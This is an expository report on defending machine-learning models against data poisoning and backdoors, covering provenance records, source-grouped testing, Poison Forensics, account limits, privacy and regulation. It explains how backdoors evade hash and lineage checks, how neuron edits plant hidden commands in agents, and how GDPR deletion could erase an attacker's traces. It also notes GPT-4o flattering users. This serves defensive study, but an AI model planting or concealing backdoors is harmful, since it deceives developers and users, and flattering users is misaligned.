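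Checking only a few steps may not be enough. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a model learned a backdoor within four batches made up entirely of poisoned data. If a trainer hid four such batches in a run of 10,000 steps and the verifier repeated 100 steps at random, the chance of hitting a poisoned one would be about 4%. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat 53% of the steps. Checking the most unusual steps first might work better than choosing at random. Storage is also a burden, since 1,000 saved copies of a model with 70 billion parameters take about 140 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

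For simple models, cryptography can replace the repetition. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis, proposes a method for linear and logistic regression. A bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the records it has authorised, which fixes the records without revealing them. The trainer commits to a training set and later supplies a proof. An auditor can then check, without seeing any customer's data, that each training step was correct and how much the training set overlaps with the authorised records.

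Now suppose that the attacker works for the supplier and put the 300 examples into file 37 before anyone computed its hash. The records then give a different answer:

| Record | What it proves | Poison added after the hash | Poison present from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone recorded it | Mismatch | Match |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved this file | Invalid, unless the attacker can sign | Valid |
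| Lineage log | Which files entered which model, if the entries are honest | Shows a file with the wrong hash | Shows file 37, with the right hash |
| Proof of training data | The claimed files produced this model | Fails if the trainer claims the original file | Succeeds |

In the last column, every check gives the correct result, but the model still has a backdoor. All four records identify the data, but none of them shows what a model would learn from it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly concludes that signatures, hashes and lineage records make a system more transparent but don't establish that it behaves safely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that hash checks also can't detect the harmful effects of shared plugins for agents.

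A backdoor can also enter without any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could add a hidden command to a capable agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that this technique, Lazarus, needs no retraining, so an accurate log of the training data would show nothing wrong. A hash of the parameters, recorded straight after training, would reveal the edit. Repeating the last training step might miss it if such a small edit fell within the tolerance $\delta$. Microsoft also found that the most advanced AI agents could identify the altered parameters.

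### Testing the data one source at a time

Provenance records can also help a defender decide which data to examine together. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group training data by source, such as a sensor, a software version or a user account. They train the model with and without each group. If the model trained without a group does better on trusted data, they remove the whole group.

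Testing training examples in groups by source extends reject on negative impact, the spam defence that tests one message at a time. A single poisoned message may change the results too little to notice, while 100 from the same account may change them clearly. Grouping also reduces the number of tests. If 10,000 examples come from 100 accounts, the defender tests 100 groups instead of 10,000 examples.

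If the defender has no trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's data at random into a training half and a test half. When they test a source, they remove its data from both halves so that a dishonest source can't influence its own evaluation.

The paper's small simulation shows why. It has 200 honest points, whose labels are more likely to be 1 when a number $x$ is above zero, and 30 poisoned points that have positive values of $x$ but the label 0. (These add up to 230, but the paper gives the total as 240.) The model's prediction switches between 0 and 1 at about $x = 0$ without the poison and at $x = 2.84$ with it. The table shows what happens when the defender removes the poisoned source.

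| Data removed | Switching point | Accuracy with the source | Accuracy without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training half only | −0.20 | 82% | 78% | Keep the source |
| From both halves | −0.20 | 82% | 93% | Remove the source |

The repaired model is the same in both rows. In the first, it loses marks for disagreeing with the poisoned test points.

Baracaldo and colleagues then simulated a network of devices under two published attacks on support vector machines, a common kind of classifier. Their method found more poisoned data than an improved version of the reject on negative impact defense. The test favored their method because each device sent either only poisoned data or only honest data. An attacker who mixed a few poisoned examples into mostly useful data would be harder to catch.

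Their attacker also wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary data unchanged, so removing its source would bring no improvement for the test to detect. Focused attacks got past the original spam defence because of this same weakness.

The published rule could also remove data from honest sources. It removes a group if accuracy rises at all without it, and small groups will sometimes fail that test by chance. A clinic with unusual patients could fail repeatedly if the trusted data contain few people like them. Requiring a minimum rise in accuracy before removing a group would protect some honest groups but let more poisoned data through.

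### From a bad output back to its examples

When someone discovers a backdoor, a lineage log may narrow the search only to a data set with millions of examples. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the examples responsible. The investigator needs the model, its full training data and at least one input on which the attack worked.

The program sorts the training examples into groups according to how they affect the model's parameters. It then makes the model approximately forget one group and checks whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. If it doesn't, that group probably didn't cause the wrong answer, and the program sets it aside. It divides the remaining examples into new groups and repeats the process until it can't rule out any more examples.

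Shan and colleagues tested this method on image and malware classifiers, against three attacks that used wrong labels and three that used correct ones. In every case, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those minimums, it would find 484 of 500 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about eight clean ones. The method also withstood four countermeasures that the researchers designed against it.

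Making a model forget groups of training examples can help an investigator trace poisoning, even though Pawelczyk and colleagues found that unlearning methods fail to undo it. The investigator needs only a rough indication of which group is responsible, whereas a repair has to remove the whole effect. After identifying the examples, the developer can train a new model without them.

The numbers come from classifiers, which are much smaller than today's language models and have a clear wrong answer to trace. The method also starts only after an attack has worked and someone has noticed it. It finds the poisoned examples but doesn't identify who supplied them, so the developer still needs a record of that. *UTrace* (2024) applies poison forensics to private collaborative learning, where several parties train a model together without showing one another their data.

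### When the source is an account

For a chatbot, recommender or spam filter, the source of an example is usually an account. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that an attacker can add malicious data to a system trained on user data just by creating an account. A verified record that an example came from account 48,213 is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the example, but it lets the operator treat everything from that account as one group.

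Limits on how much each account can contribute are harder to evade if they also apply to groups of accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device. This makes fake accounts more expensive, but it also makes it harder for honest people who share a device or have no phone to take part.

Grouping examples by account could also strengthen the certified defence in which many models vote. The original version assigns each example to a model by its content, so an attacker with 1,000 examples may influence hundreds of models. If the operator instead assigned all of an account's examples to the same model, one account could change at most one vote. A prediction that won by 80 votes to 20 would then withstand 29 dishonest accounts, however much each posted. The guarantee would not protect against someone with 1,000 accounts.

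Waiting before training on new data gives the operator time to find fake accounts. Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying Wikipedia's snapshots for a similar reason. Suppose a site finds and removes half of the remaining fakes every ten days. If it waits 30 days and then discards everything from the accounts it has removed, only an eighth of the fakes' data gets through. But the site's model would always be a month behind, a serious drawback for a spam filter. The filter could train on new reports immediately, giving each a small weight that increases as the reporter's account ages.

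An operator that keeps earlier versions of a model can restore one if a later version goes wrong, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began flattering people. The operator can use the lineage log to work out how far back to go. If a model learns from new data every week and the poison entered 20 weeks ago, all 20 later versions may contain the backdoor. The operator can restore the version before them and retrain it on the 20 weeks of data, leaving out data from the suspect accounts. This is possible only if the operator kept both the old model and the data. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection could take more than a year in the hospital scenarios, so the operator would need to keep both for longer than many organisations might plan.

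Keeping records of where training data came from conflicts with privacy. Per-account limits and investigations require a lasting link between each example and an account, but many people use a service expecting it not to keep such a link. The operator can replace account names with codes made from a secret key and still group examples by account. These codes aren't anonymous, though, because anyone with the key can link them back to people.

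Deletion is harder to reconcile with keeping records of training data. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, gives people the right in many circumstances to have their personal data erased. An attacker could post poison, wait for the next round of training and then ask the operator to delete the account. The examples would disappear from the data set while their effect stayed in the model, leaving an investigator with nothing to trace. The operator could keep a hash of each deleted example and a note of which models used it. An investigator could then check a copy that someone else had saved against the hash, but could not recover the example from the hash alone. Old models are also a problem because they may have memorised some of the deleted data.

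### What governments require and recommend

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine and hiring. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or the pretrained models that developers build on. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028.

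The clause requires a result but doesn't name a method, so a developer has to decide whether hashes, filtering or something else is appropriate. Since August 2, 2025, most developers of new general-purpose models have also had to document the type and provenance of their training data, and all have had to publish a summary of it. These documents might show that a model was trained on a poisoned source, but a summary can't identify a poisoned file.

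The NSA's guidance on AI data security, which American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued together on May 22, 2025, is more specific but not binding. It recommends hashes to check data in storage and in transit, signatures on trusted revisions, and a signed record of where the data came from, in which people can add entries but not change old ones. Following this advice would protect an organisation well against an attacker who broke into the download server, but much less against one who worked for the supplier, so the guidance also calls for checks on the data themselves.

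The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (March 2025) gives developers and regulators common terms for the attacks and reviews the defences, including hashes for data sets downloaded from the web. It is voluntary and sets no pass-or-fail standard for developers.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a detailed framework for protecting models from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for protecting them from tampering. They want NIST to write a voluntary one that covers a model's whole life. They also want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence teams attack the developers' infrastructure, and private security companies try to poison frontier models.
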